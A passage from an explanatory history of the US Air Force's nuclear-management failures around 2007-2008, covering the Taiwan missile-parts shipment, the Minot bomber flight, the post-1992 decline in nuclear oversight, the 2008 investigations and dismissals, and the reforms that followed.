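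The most direct warning came in May 2007, when the assemblies were already in Taiwan. Air Force auditors checked a sample of 21 kinds of missile component at Hill and found 20 not properly accounted for, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns*.

Donald thought that units in the missile force rarely looked for their own problems or asked what had caused them. One squadron in the missile maintenance group at Hill completed only 36 percent of its scheduled core inspections in a year. The group's quality inspectors recorded no faults in the control of parts in 2007, yet Donald's team found many, including a part in a container tagged "EMPTY."

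Outside inspections did little to correct this. During a 2006 nuclear surety inspection at Malmstrom, inspectors found that maintenance crews had used the wrong tool and not tracked their steps, and that a supervisor had not given a required warning. They attributed all three faults to "oversight." The wing got the right tool, briefed its staff on the importance of procedures and decided that "a simple reminder" was enough. Donald objected that neither the inspectors nor the wing had considered whether the faults were signs of a wider problem. He also thought that when inspectors assigned the cause themselves, the unit no longer felt the problem was its own.

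Inspectors' ratings could also be odd. At F.E. Warren in 2005, they rated missed monthly fire extinguisher checks as a major fault, but called it minor when a team entered a work cage in a missile silo before finishing the safety checklist.

### Did it have the same origin as the Minot flight?

Donald blamed both incidents on "the gradual erosion of nuclear standards" and on poor oversight by Air Force leaders. He listed three underlying problems: scattered authority, a lack of self-criticism and a decline in nuclear expertise.

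The two failures look alike. Airmen at Minot trusted a schedule, depot staff trusted a stock number, and both groups skipped a check that required them to look inside. The Air Force had also dropped stricter controls in both areas, no longer requiring signatures when crews moved bomber weapons and abandoning the central database for missile parts.

But the Defense Logistics Agency, its contractor and the Army, rather than the Air Force, made many of the mistakes behind the Taiwan shipment. Some of these mistakes were also common in general logistics. In 2006, for example, inspectors found that item managers at an Air Force depot in Oklahoma City did not know how to update the system that held delivery addresses. The depot workers at Hill may never have had a nuclear surety culture to lose. Air Force leaders were more clearly at fault, because they put nuclear parts into a system with these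 known weaknesses and left them there.

Donald's evidence for a gradual decline is also indirect. He showed that the Air Force had abandoned controls and ignored repeated warnings, but his published findings include no error rates from the San Antonio years for comparison. Some of the faults his team recorded, such as peeling paint and missing dust caps, have no obvious connection to the shipment. Most of his investigators came from the Navy's reactor program and may have judged Air Force workshops by the Navy's standards.

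His case for weak oversight is stronger, partly because of how the missile force responded to Minot. Twentieth Air Force stopped work for training and briefed its units on the basic facts, but did not require them to look for similar weaknesses of their own. When Donald's team visited Hill in the spring of 2008, the two groups responsible for missile engineering and maintenance had never received the report on the Minot flight. They read it at the team's request, and both found useful lessons in it.

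## Why did the nuclear mission lose its owners after 1992?

In 1990 one four-star general, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC), answered for all the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. By 2007, at most headquarters, the most senior people working mainly on nuclear weapons were colonels or mid-level civilians. The Air Force had good reasons for breaking up SAC in 1992, but a series of smaller changes over the next 15 years left no headquarters focused on the bombers' nuclear work.

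### Why the Air Force ended SAC

According to the official explanation in the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Air Command*, the danger of a massive nuclear war had diminished, and "strategic" and "tactical" missions no longer differed meaningfully. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, B-52s bombed Iraqi ground troops while F-117 fighters attacked strategic targets in Baghdad (Jamieson 2015, *A Reorganized Air Force*).

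SAC's commander admitted that it "was not prepared to participate in a conventional war of that magnitude." The remark appears in the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), from a task force chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger. SAC had also guarded its aircraft so closely that, from Vietnam to the Gulf, regional commanders had to negotiate for its bombers and tankers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of the Cold War Air Force* (2012).

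General Merrill McPeak, a former fighter pilot who became Air Force chief of staff in October 1990, wanted a single command with all the aircraft needed for a regional war. "What separates strategic from tactical?" he asked. "The target doesn't care." McPeak recalled that he and Donald Rice, the Air Force's civilian secretary, had made all the fundamental decisions by the end of 1990. The air war against Iraq began in January 1991, so SAC's difficulties in the fighting strengthened the case for an existing plan.

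General George Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, agreed with the decision to close it. He expected cuts to leave SAC with fewer than 85,000 people and at most 200 bombers, none of them on alert. "Is that a major command?" he asked. He preferred closing SAC to keeping a "shrunken, truncated version" of it.

The planners did not worry about losing SAC's nuclear culture, because Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, had nuclear weapons too. McPeak had once been responsible for 300 of them at a base in Britain and said "no one was better at keeping track of them than me." This reasoning was reasonable in 1992, but it relied on officers who had learned the work during the Cold War and would eventually retire.

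### Where the bombers and missiles went

On June 1, 1992, the Air Force merged SAC's bombers and missiles with the fighters in the new Air Combat Command and gave most of the tankers to Air Mobility Command. The missiles moved again in 1993, to Air Force Space Command, which nearly doubled in size. McPeak said at the time that the missiles fit better with a command whose main business was launching and controlling spacecraft. He later called his decision to put them under Air Combat Command "stupid."

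U.S. Strategic Command took over planning for nuclear war, and its leadership would rotate between the Air Force and the Navy. *History of the United States Strategic Command* (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004) explains that in October 2002 the Pentagon replaced it with a new command of the same name that also took over military space operations. The new command later took on missile defense, intelligence and computer networks. Schlesinger's task force found that people had assumed the nuclear mission could continue without attention while the staff set up the new missions. Strategic Command also had no B-52s under its daily control, although some officials thought it was supervising them.

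The Air Force had foreseen that bombers might be neglected in a command dominated by fighters. It had moved transport aircraft and special operations forces out of Tactical Air Command because they needed more attention than a fighter command could easily give. So in 1992 it put the bombers under Eighth Air Force, which had been a bomber headquarters since the Second World War.

This protection did not last. The Defense Science Board found that the Air Force later gave Eighth Air Force several non-nuclear missions, cut its staff, and transferred responsibility for B-52 operations, training and maintenance to Air Combat Command. Thirteen of the 31 posts in the Air Force's component of Strategic Command were vacant. By 2007 no headquarters above the bomber wings concentrated on the wings' nuclear mission. These later changes explain the loss of mission ownership at least as well as the end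 of SAC does.

### Who still worked on nuclear weapons

The board measured the decline by identifying the most senior person in each organization whose main daily work was nuclear.

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed assistant reporting directly to the secretary | Deputy to an assistant with several missions |
| Pentagon policy office | Deputy assistant secretary | Mid-level civilian |
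| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |
| Command responsible for nuclear operations | Four-star general (SAC) | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force command in charge of the bombers | The same four-star general | Colonel |
| Bomber headquarters below that command | Two three-star generals | One three-star general with several missions |

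The board's test overstates the decline. A four-star officer still led Strategic Command in 2007, but the board did not count him because nuclear deterrence was only one of his missions. The board also left out Twentieth Air Force, whose two-star commander still worked full time on missiles. In other respects, the table understates the decline. Strategic Command had divided its nuclear work among 24 offices, and an officer one rank too junior held its most senior nuclear post, which called for a colonel or Navy captain.

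Rank matters because a colonel may know the work as well as a general but has less power to get money and people for it. The board thought each headquarters could have justified its own change, but that almost nobody had considered what would happen if they all did the same thing.

The problem extended beyond the Air Force. In a second report, Schlesinger's task force called the Joint Staff a "minimal contributor" to nuclear deterrence and found that its exercises rarely included nuclear training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Second Bite*.

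### Training, promotion and money

B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. These were estimates from interviews, but changes in the training courses support them. In 1992 each bomber crew flew twelve training missions, ten of them nuclear. By 2006 new crews commonly arrived at their units certified only for conventional combat.

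By 2007, the course for new B-52 crews at Barksdale had no nuclear flights and only one nuclear simulator session, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear missions. A graduate could spend 120 days on Guam in a conventional role before qualifying for the nuclear one. These priorities were understandable, since commanders needed the bombers for actual wars. Bombers had flown conventional missions for decades, but the board thought it was new for the entire B-52 force to focus on them more or less permanently.

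Officers could also see what the Air Force rewarded. Between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted to major, lieutenant colonel and colonel at rates 4 to 14 percent below the average for most Air Force officers, and 1 to 14 percent below the rates for comparable officers without that experience. These figures do not prove that promotion boards penalized nuclear work, because officers with and without nuclear experience may have differed in other ways. But the boards could see each officer's record of overseas deployments, and people who looked after nuclear weapons at home had fewer chances to deploy.

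Schlesinger's task force also reported that funding for strategic forces fell by about 65 percent between 1990 and 2007, after inflation. It considered this clearly disproportionate, but that depends on what the cut is compared with. Funding fell by more than the number of types of Air Force nuclear system (35 percent), but by less than the planned cut in deployed strategic warheads (about 75 percent). The budget category also included some non-nuclear forces, and part of the saving must have come from canceling new weapons rather than neglecting old ones.

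Staffing figures show the strain more directly. One munitions unit went from 94 authorized posts for nuclear weapons maintenance to 33. Some of the reduction made sense because the Air Force had retired one of the unit's weapon systems, but the Air Force's own manpower agency later concluded that the cut was too large.

### How inspections became easier

Strategic Air Command's inspectors used to arrive with less than an hour's warning. In a single visit they typically tested a unit's weapons handling, readiness for war and general effectiveness. After 1992, Air Combat Command stopped nuclear readiness inspections of the bombers for about three years. The inspections resumed in March 1996, but by 2004 the rules required only one every five years, so an airman could complete an assignment to a nuclear unit without going through one.

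Most inspections now followed a published schedule. Units prepared intensively, passed, and then relaxed until the next one approached. Even a "no-notice" inspection began 72 hours after the unit heard about it. Some Air Force officers argued that a unit could do little to prepare in that time. Schlesinger's task force replied that a real crisis might come with even less warning.

The inspections also covered less, sometimes only the preparation of one bomber. The Air Force had not held a large exercise of the whole nuclear process since 1995. Larry Welch, who led the board's Minot inquiry, told senators in February 2008 that the scope of inspections was "too thin," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. The inspectors' average time in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007, and a typical team might borrow up to half its members from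 other organizations.

Nuclear surety inspections continued throughout. Air Force units passed 126 of 149 between 1988 and 1991, or about 85 percent. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007 they passed all 18. If each inspection still had an 85 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of such a run would be

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5 percent.

That perfect run could therefore have been luck, but the Minot flight took place a month before it ended, so inspectors were more likely missing faults. Results had also been erratic, with only five passes in ten inspections in 2003. Schlesinger's task force concluded, "Something is clearly wrong," after looking at the pass rates of the previous ten years.

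### The warnings of 1995, 1998 and 2006

In 1995 the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety, a Pentagon panel, found bomber units proud of their nuclear work and highly competent at it. But it warned that their experience would not last unless commanders deliberately renewed it. The committee predicted that if Air Combat Command paid less attention to the nuclear mission, the attitudes of crews and unit commanders would change as people trained under Strategic Air Command left. The Defense Science Board's interviews with crews after the Minot flight suggest that this is roughly what happened.

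The Defense Science Board (1998) issued a broader warning in a report on nuclear deterrence by a task force that Welch also chaired. The task force wanted the Pentagon to immediately reverse its declining regard for nuclear expertise. The Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy departments jointly oversee the stockpile, had met nine times in 1994 but only once a year since. The Air Force's vision for the next century did not mention nuclear deterrence. The task force recommended a single plan for the whole nuclear force, with a steering committee to guide it.

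In 2006 another of the board's task forces described senior Pentagon officials' attention to nuclear weapons management as "minimal at best." It concluded that the existing organization and programs could not meet "the nation's minimum needs," as the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported. The public version of the task force's report appeared in December, less than nine months before the Minot flight.

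Welch's later inquiry found that senior leaders had apparently received all three reports well but had carried out few of the recommendations with lasting effect. It did not explain why, but the reports offer some clues. The 1995 and 1998 panels both praised the units that handled the weapons, and Welch's 1998 task force also welcomed the savings the Pentagon had made on nuclear forces. A busy official could reasonably have concluded from this that the problem was real but not urgent.

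The reports also combined their warnings about management with more contentious subjects. The 1998 report covered arms control and the future of the warhead laboratories. Coverage of the 2006 report, such as Physics Today's *Defense science board seeks consensus on US nuclear arsenal* (2006), concentrated on its call for national agreement about the purpose of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Posture at a Crossroad, Defense Science Board Says* noted that the report came out as the administration prepared to ask Congress for a new weapons production complex. Skeptics could easily read the report as an argument for new weapons rather than a warning about the care of existing ones.

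In the 1990s the Air Force did restore readiness inspections, create a headquarters directorate for nuclear matters, and begin rebuilding its records of who had nuclear experience. But the directorate also dealt with the spread of weapons to other countries, and the Air Force reorganized this part of its headquarters several times. According to the 2006 task force, no office there still had "nuclear" in its name. By late 2007 the headquarters again had a nuclear operations division, led by a colonel. Lasting reform needed a senior leader to keep pushing for it, and the panels had complained that there wasn't one.

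### What the missile force and the Navy kept

The missile force changed parent commands twice in two years, but it kept its own headquarters, Twentieth Air Force, which had no other mission. The Defense Science Board believed this had preserved the crews' focus, though some people in the force thought the renaming of their units from "strategic missile wings" to "space wings" meant the nuclear mission mattered less. Support for the missiles was more scattered, so the crews' headquarters did not protect the parts that went to Taiwan. At least four organizations shared the work of maintaining and buying nuclear equipment, and Donald's investigation of the shipment found that the missile engineers had no "clear major command owner."

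The Navy kept both its operating force and its technical support together. It manages submarine missiles "from cradle to grave," according to a Defense Science Board (2008) report on nuclear skills. The Navy continued to track its nuclear specialists and plan their careers after the Cold War, while the Air Force let its tracking system deteriorate. Submarine crews patrolled somewhat less often, but their work otherwise changed little.

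Yet the Navy's headquarters staff lost seniority much as the Air Force's did, with a mid-level civilian replacing a one-star admiral. This suggests that high-ranking staff in Washington matter less than an organization that does the nuclear work every day and has the authority to manage it. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Air Force, because a ballistic missile submarine has essentially one job, while commanders wanted the B-52s for every major war after 1990.

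## What did the 2008 investigations conclude, and who was dismissed?

The official investigators in 2008 agreed that senior leaders had neglected the nuclear mission for years and that too few generals worked on it full time, but they disagreed about how far to reorganize the Air Force. In June, between the first report and the last, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Moseley.

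### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board task force that studied the Minot flight made 16 recommendations, four of them on the handling and inspection of weapons. The task force wanted signed transfers, separate storage, and a wing commander's approval each time a nuclear-capable missile left the storage area. It also wanted readiness inspectors to test everything a bomber unit would have to do in a nuclear crisis, including its work with refueling tankers.

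The board warned that better procedures could not by themselves prevent another incident, so ten recommendations dealt with training and with who ran the mission. It asked for an assistant secretary of defense for nuclear matters, reporting directly to the secretary, and for generals or admirals to work on nuclear matters every day at Strategic Command and at the Air Force and Navy headquarters. It also wanted a single technical organization, modeled on the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs, to look after the Air Force's nuclear systems, and it recommended restoring nuclear training flights for new B-52 crews. In its last two recommendations, the board asked national leaders to affirm the importance of deterrence often and the defense secretary to find a way to make the lessons last.

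The B-52 squadrons would also take turns at full-time nuclear duty. During its turn, a squadron would train for deterrence and answer to the Air Force component of Strategic Command. That would give the squadron and the headquarters above it a daily reason to think about nuclear work.

The board considered going further and putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces into a single numbered air force, the level of headquarters between a wing and a major command. It saw some advantages but rejected the idea because the Air Force would have to restructure several commands at once, the change would almost certainly have unintended consequences, and the upheaval might delay the repairs that the bomber force needed immediately. This caution was reasonable after 15 years of reorganizations with unforeseen effects. But the board's alternative relied on the headquarters that had let the mission decline,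 and the board had found that earlier recommendations to those headquarters rarely had a lasting effect.

### Why Gates removed the Air Force's leaders

Admiral Donald's report on the Taiwan shipment was dated May 22, 2008. On June 5, Gates announced that he had accepted the resignations of Wynne and Moseley. Garamone reported in *Gates* that the secretary had asked for them. Wynne said recent events had persuaded him that it was "time for a new leader to take the stick," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Top two Air Force leaders resign* (2008).

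In the briefing published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Gates gave four reasons. The Air Force's leaders had lost focus on perhaps their most sensitive mission and had let its standards decline. They had paid more attention only after two internationally sensitive incidents, and even then they had not started a thorough investigation until he intervened. The Taiwan shipment was the trigger because this second incident convinced him that the problems went well beyond Minot and Barksdale.

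Donald had identified a substantial number of generals and colonels who might deserve discipline. Gates decided that punishing them would not be enough to deal with the wider decline.

Gates's first two reasons were partly about other people's decisions, because Donald traced the problems back at least ten years and Moseley had been chief of staff only since September 2005. The other two concerned the leaders' own response, for which they were more clearly answerable. Yet the Air Force had investigated the Minot flight and commissioned a wider review of its nuclear procedures, which was finished in February 2008. In the Taiwan case, the Air Force had little time to start its own inquiry, because Gates appointed Donald only five days after officials realized what they had shipped. Gates had a stronger case if he meant that the Air Force's inquiries had not gone deep enough, since Donald's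 team took a few weeks to find weaknesses that Air Force commanders had not corrected or reported.

Some people suspected that Gates had other motives. He had accused military officers of "next-war-itis," a preoccupation with future wars at the expense of those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had criticized the Air Force's efforts to supply drones. Air Force leaders also wanted to buy more F-22 fighters than he did, so the dispute was partly about budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case* pointed out that Gates had clashed repeatedly with both men and had not mentioned this when explaining their removal.

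Gates denied that these disputes played a part. On June 5 he said he had based his decision entirely on Donald's report. Four days later he told Air Force personnel that he would not have felt the need to replace their leaders if the nuclear mission had not declined so seriously. According to the U.S. Air Force, he also rejected the idea that the report was merely the "last straw." The timing supports him, and Donald's findings were serious enough to explain the dismissals. But Gates could have kept Wynne and Moseley and told them to fix the problems. Asked whether they were unable or unwilling to do so, he said only that he wanted a new perspective and accountability. The earlier disputes may well have made him less inclined to give them another chance.

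In his *Statement of Senator Carl Levin on the Resignations* (2008), the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee welcomed the emphasis on accountability, which he said had been absent from the defense secretary's office "for too long."

Gates recommended Michael Donley, the Pentagon's director of administration, and General Norton Schwartz, the head of U.S. Transportation Command, as successors, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Gates Announces Recommendations on Senior Air Force Leadership Positions* (2008). Schwartz had spent his career in transport and special operations, and Schlesinger's task force later counted it as an advantage that he came from neither the bomber nor the fighter community.

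Gates left it to the new leaders to judge the other officers. On September 25, Donley announced disciplinary letters for six generals and nine colonels over the Taiwan shipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Urges Changes in Air Force Nuke Operations*. Gates had mentioned removal from command as a possible penalty, and three colonels had already lost their posts over the Minot flight. The officers Donley punished received lighter penalties, although Donald had found the same kind of failure in both cases.

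### Schlesinger's first report: the Air Force

In June 2008, Gates appointed an outside panel under James Schlesinger to advise him on how to repair the nuclear mission. Its eight members included a retired Air Force general, a retired admiral and several former Pentagon officials. They had 60 days to examine the Air Force and 120 to examine the whole Defense Department.

The first report, by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, described five trends since the Cold War:

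- Nuclear units had become part of organizations with other priorities.
- The Air Force put overwhelming emphasis on conventional operations.
- The people who worked on nuclear weapons every day held lower ranks than before.
- The Air Force had come to value the mission, and those who performed it, less.
- No single command argued for the money and people that nuclear forces needed.

The panel blamed Air Force leaders directly, both for devaluing nuclear forces and for failing to foresee what would follow. Some commanders said they were shocked to learn that airmen had ignored technical orders. The panel found their surprise "itself surprising," because the commanders' own staffs and inspectors regularly checked compliance. It also noted that its members had learned from the press, not from any Air Force leader, about a recent mishandling of ICBM code components.

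Of the panel's 33 recommendations, 18 dealt with leadership and culture, 11 with organization, and four with supply and engineering. The panel wanted some inspections to be unannounced and readiness inspections at least every three years instead of every five. It asked the Air Force to tell promotion boards that the service needed experienced nuclear officers, and to give people in key nuclear jobs the same credit as those who deployed overseas.

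Deployments could leave nuclear units short of staff. An airman could volunteer online for a year in Iraq or Afghanistan without a supervisor's knowledge, and the home unit often got no replacement until the tour ended. The unit's staffing reports still showed the job as filled. The panel wanted nuclear commanders to be able to challenge these requests.

Its main proposal was a new major command, Air Force Strategic Command. The Air Force would create it by renaming Air Force Space Command, which already had the ICBMs, and adding all the bombers, including the B-1, which no longer had a nuclear role. Eighth Air Force would give up its intelligence and computer-warfare work and concentrate on bombers. Regional commanders could still borrow the bombers for conventional wars. A four-star general would be responsible for the nuclear forces and argue for their budget.

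The panel said it did not want to re-create Strategic Air Command. Air Force leaders preferred to work within the existing commands, but the panel thought smaller changes would not address some of the main causes. The weakness of its plan was that the proposed command would also mix missions, combining missiles, satellites and conventional bombing, and the panel had blamed such a mixture for inattention elsewhere. The panel assumed these missions belonged together because Strategic Command, which would use the forces, was responsible for all of them.

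By the panel's own count, the Air Force had acted on 30 of the 33 recommendations by December. That count was generous, since the Air Force had decided to create Air Force Global Strike Command rather than the command the panel had designed. The three recommendations it did not adopt concerned the deployment of key nuclear personnel, and it planned to add more posts instead.

### Schlesinger's second report: the rest of the Pentagon

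*Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, traced part of the Air Force's neglect to the Pentagon. It found a "distressing degree of inattention" to nuclear deterrence among senior military and civilian leaders. About 40 offices under the defense secretary dealt with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and none was responsible for deterrence as a whole.

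The panel proposed an assistant secretary for deterrence and wanted Strategic Command to give up some of its nine main missions. It also wanted the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to stop grading nuclear units and only check how well the services' inspectors graded them, because it believed the agency's inspections largely duplicated the services' own. But units would then depend entirely on service inspectors for their grades, only months after the panel had found serious faults in the Air Force's inspections.

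The Navy came out better. Schlesinger told reporters that it had kept its nuclear mission "encapsulated" and its morale high, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought this had protected the Navy from many of the Air Force's problems. The panel nevertheless saw "fraying around the edges":

- The Navy had not done what was needed to keep its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile in service, despite several orders from the defense secretary.
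- It did not adequately inspect the nuclear work of its E-6B command-and-control aircraft.
- It had cut programs that assess communications with the missile submarines by about half since 2000.
- Nuclear experience was likely to become rare among admirals who had not served in submarines.

Most of these weaknesses lay outside the submarine crews, which the panel found highly motivated and fully engaged. The panel recommended that the Navy assess its own nuclear work every two years and raise the head of Strategic Systems Programs to three-star rank.

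When the panel presented these findings in January 2009, Gates thanked its members but "disciplined no one," an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine complained. The Air Force's leaders had lost their jobs in the name of accountability, and the editorial asked who should answer for failures in the Pentagon itself. An association that supports the Air Force publishes the magazine, so the editorial was hardly neutral, but its complaint has some merit. The panel had concluded that inattention across the Defense Department contributed to the Air Force's own, and Gates had been defense secretary since December 2006, months before the Minot flight.

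The Air Force, however, had lost track of warheads and missile parts, whereas the panel criticized the secretary's office mainly for poor policy and oversight. That difference may justify a milder response, but it does not explain why nobody in the office faced any penalty.

### Where the panels differed

| | Defense Science Board | Schlesinger, first report | Schlesinger, second report |
|---|---|---|---|
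| Published | February 2008 | September 2008 | December 2008 |
| Subject | The Minot flight | The Air Force | The whole Defense Department |
| Recommendations | 16 | 33 | 82 |
| Bombers and missiles | Keep the existing commands and make every level responsible | Put them in one major command | Supported the decision to create AFGSC |
| New Pentagon post | Assistant secretary reporting directly to the defense secretary | None | Assistant secretary within the policy office |

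Both panels wanted tougher inspections, better careers for nuclear specialists and a stronger Eighth Air Force. They also supported rotating B-52 squadrons through nuclear duty, though Schlesinger's panel wanted each turn to last a year instead of the four months the Air Force had planned.

The Defense Science Board and Schlesinger's panel disagreed mainly about the cause of inattention. The board thought people would concentrate on nuclear work if their daily jobs required it, whichever command they belonged to. The panel thought they would not stay focused for long unless a powerful general depended on the mission's success, though the panel admitted that a new organization would not restore the culture by itself.

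The panels also differed on whether to discuss nuclear policy. The board declined to debate what the weapons were for. The United States had a large stockpile and would keep a significant one for a very long time, and the board considered this reason enough to look after it properly. Schlesinger's panel thought airmen and sailors also needed to hear why deterrence mattered, and its second report discussed which weapons the country should keep.

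### Repairing surety or promoting nuclear weapons?

In *The Minot Investigations*, Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the second report had moved from fixing problems to advocating nuclear weapons. He accepted that many of its recommendations were reasonable, but the panel also wanted a successor to the nuclear Tomahawk, and formal requirements for modernizing or replacing the air-launched cruise missile and the fighters that carry nuclear bombs in Europe. Kristensen argued these choices belonged to the incoming Obama administration, especially since the panel had said that cuts should be policy decisions made at the highest level.

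He partly blamed Gates's instructions. Gates had asked the panel to sustain public confidence that the Pentagon handled nuclear weapons safely, and to "bolster" international understanding of the deterrent's continuing role and credibility. The panel's members could reasonably believe that the second task allowed them to discuss future weapons.

The sharpest dispute was over the roughly 200 US nuclear bombs in Europe. U.S. European Command, the regional military headquarters, thought long-range forces elsewhere could deter an attack just as credibly and at lower cost. The panel called this view too narrow, arguing that the bombs tied the United States to its allies and discouraged those allies from building their own. Kristensen replied that the United States had protected its allies in Northeast Asia without nuclear weapons on their territory since the early 1990s. He added that few of the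 30 or so countries under American protection were likely to build a bomb in any case.

Part of this dispute directly concerned surety, a more practical matter than the bombs' symbolic value. An Air Force review in early 2008 had concluded that the European storage sites would need considerable additional resources to meet Pentagon security standards. Later that year, the panel found that security there met or exceeded both US and NATO standards. Kristensen drew attention to the contrast.

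The panel's best argument for discussing policy was that people neglect a mission when their leaders show little interest in it. Schlesinger said the services had "picked up clues" over the years that senior officials cared less about deterrence, and had lowered their own interest in response. During the panel's first inquiry, a wing commander said, "Just as we fight for a purpose, we also deter for a purpose," and added that nobody above him had made this point. The Air Force had also withdrawn intelligence officers from the missile wings, so crews on alert rarely heard about the threats they were there to deter.

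This is a good argument for leaders to explain the mission, visit the units and pay for enough staff. It does not show that crews would handle weapons more carefully if the Navy had a new cruise missile or the bombs stayed in Europe. The Navy neglected its nuclear Tomahawk while its missile submarines kept performing well. Surety rules must also work for weapons being retired, like the missiles flown from Minot.

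Kristensen thought nuclear weapons received less attention because they were no longer central to American security. That may explain why ambitious officers and busy officials turned to other work. But careless handling remains just as dangerous, and the Defense Science Board's narrower case for reform holds whichever side is right about the future of the arsenal.

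## What did the Air Force rebuild between 2008 and 2013?

On October 24, 2008, four months after Gates dismissed the Air Force's leaders, their successors announced about 100 actions to repair its nuclear work. Over the next five years, the Air Force created a new command, tightened control of its weapons and parts, and inspected its units much more strictly. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (April 2013), from Larry Welch's task force, called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined." That same month, 19 launch officers at Minot lost their authority to stand alert.

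### The 2008 roadmap

The U.S. Air Force's plan, *Reinvigorating the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2008), became known as the nuclear roadmap. A group led by Major General Donald Alston wrote it, drawing on seven earlier reviews. The group accepted that leaders at many levels had failed to give the nuclear mission proper emphasis. For most actions, it named a responsible office and set a deadline, usually within 18 months.

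At the Pentagon, Alston took charge of A10, a new staff office for nuclear matters that opened on November 1, 2008, McNeil reported in *Air Force Reorganizes Nuclear Commands*. Unlike the colonel who had led the headquarters' nuclear work in 2007, Alston was a two-star general and answered directly to the chief of staff. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley and the chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, also set up a Nuclear Oversight Board, which would meet at least every three months with the two of them as co-chairs.

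The Nuclear Weapons Center at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, which had opened in 2006, became responsible for engineering, supply and maintenance that the Air Force had scattered in the 1990s. The center would also store all nuclear-related parts that the bases did not need to keep. Staff would first move these parts out of Defense Logistics Agency warehouses and track each one by serial number, partly by hand. The Air Force expected a fully automated system to take over the tracking in 2013.

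The bomber force began a rotation called the Global Deterrence Force, in which one B-52 squadron at a time concentrated on nuclear work for a year. The Air Force added a fourth B-52 squadron, at Minot, so that regional commanders would still have enough bombers. The Defense Science Board had proposed moving the bombers under Strategic Command, but Air Force officials said in 2009 that U.S. Joint Forces Command had operational control. The rotation therefore gave crews nuclear practice without the proposed move.

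Some of the most useful changes were small rules that dealt directly with the mistakes at Minot. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009), the Air Force banned storing nuclear and nonnuclear weapons in the same structure. Schedulers had to record in writing any change to the approved weekly schedule that affected major maintenance. The B-52 manual now included inspection requirements for ferry flights and called for two weapons-qualified people to accept the weapons. The Air Force also resumed nuclear flight and simulator training for new B-52 crews.

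By September 2009 the Air Force had closed 74 of the 107 unclassified recommendations in three reports on the Minot flight. It closed two of the 74 because it decided it could not carry them out. One was the Defense Science Board's proposal for a single technical organization, which officials called impractical. All three recommendations on leadership were still open, including one on recruiting and keeping nuclear specialists. The inspector general warned that the momentum would not last without continued money and staff.

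The Air Force at first increased spending on the overhaul, from about $85 million in fiscal year 2008 to an expected total of about $270 million in 2009, according to Baker (2008), in *Air Force officials to establish new nuclear major command*.

The roadmap also called for a "zero defect" culture in nuclear work, where Alston's group thought the Air Force had wrongly applied "risk management." Donley had been blunter in August 2008, saying of nuclear risk, "We should be eliminating risk." The group conceded that nobody can eliminate all of it. It defended extra checks as "purposeful inefficiency," a sensible response after years in which the Air Force had dropped signatures and special warehouses to save effort. Demanding no defects at all went further, and the Defense Science Board later found that this demand was causing trouble.

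### Why a new command?

The Air Force put its B-52s, B-2s and ICBMs under a new command, Air Force Global Strike Command (AFGSC). Schlesinger's panel had proposed converting Air Force Space Command instead. Space Command was about to take on the Air Force's computer-warfare units, so the panel's plan would have made one general responsible for space, computer warfare and nuclear weapons. Schwartz explained that this "perhaps was too much for a single organization."

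The B-1 bombers stayed in Air Combat Command because Donley did not want to lose ten years of experience in using bombers to support ground troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2008). The nuclear bombs and fighters in Europe also stayed under their existing command, and Eighth Air Force gave up its intelligence and computer-warfare work. This arrangement fit the panel's diagnosis better than the panel's own plan did, because it left fewer competing missions for the new headquarters. Its bombers still had to be available for conventional wars.

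AFGSC had a three-star commander, although the panel had wanted a four-star. The panel's executive director, James Blackwell, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this made "really no substantive difference" if the commander reported directly to the chief of staff and had a four-star general's access to resources. But in 2012, people in the command pointed out to the Defense Science Board that their commander ranked below the heads of other operational commands, even though Air Force leaders kept calling the nuclear mission "Job 1."

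AFGSC was the missile wings' fourth major command since 1992, and the board hoped it would be the last. The board credited AFGSC with giving the wings a clear chain of command and thought this had helped morale. But so many organizations still supplied parts for bombers and ICBMs that the board wanted one authority to coordinate them, much as investigators had in 2008.

### Tougher inspections

The roadmap required the Air Force inspector general to oversee every nuclear surety inspection. By July 2009 the service had also formed a core team of experienced inspectors to join 10 to 14 inspections a year and added unannounced visits.

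Inspectors had become stricter well before these changes took effect. The Washington Times (2009) and Stars and Stripes (2008) reported the 2008 failures, and most of the later results come from Air Force announcements.

| Date | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Missile wing, Minot | Failed |
| May 2008 | Bomb wing, Minot | Failed |
| October to November 2008 | Missile wing, Malmstrom | Failed |
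| December 2008 | Missile wing, F.E. Warren | Failed |
| November 2009 | Two wings at Kirtland | Failed |
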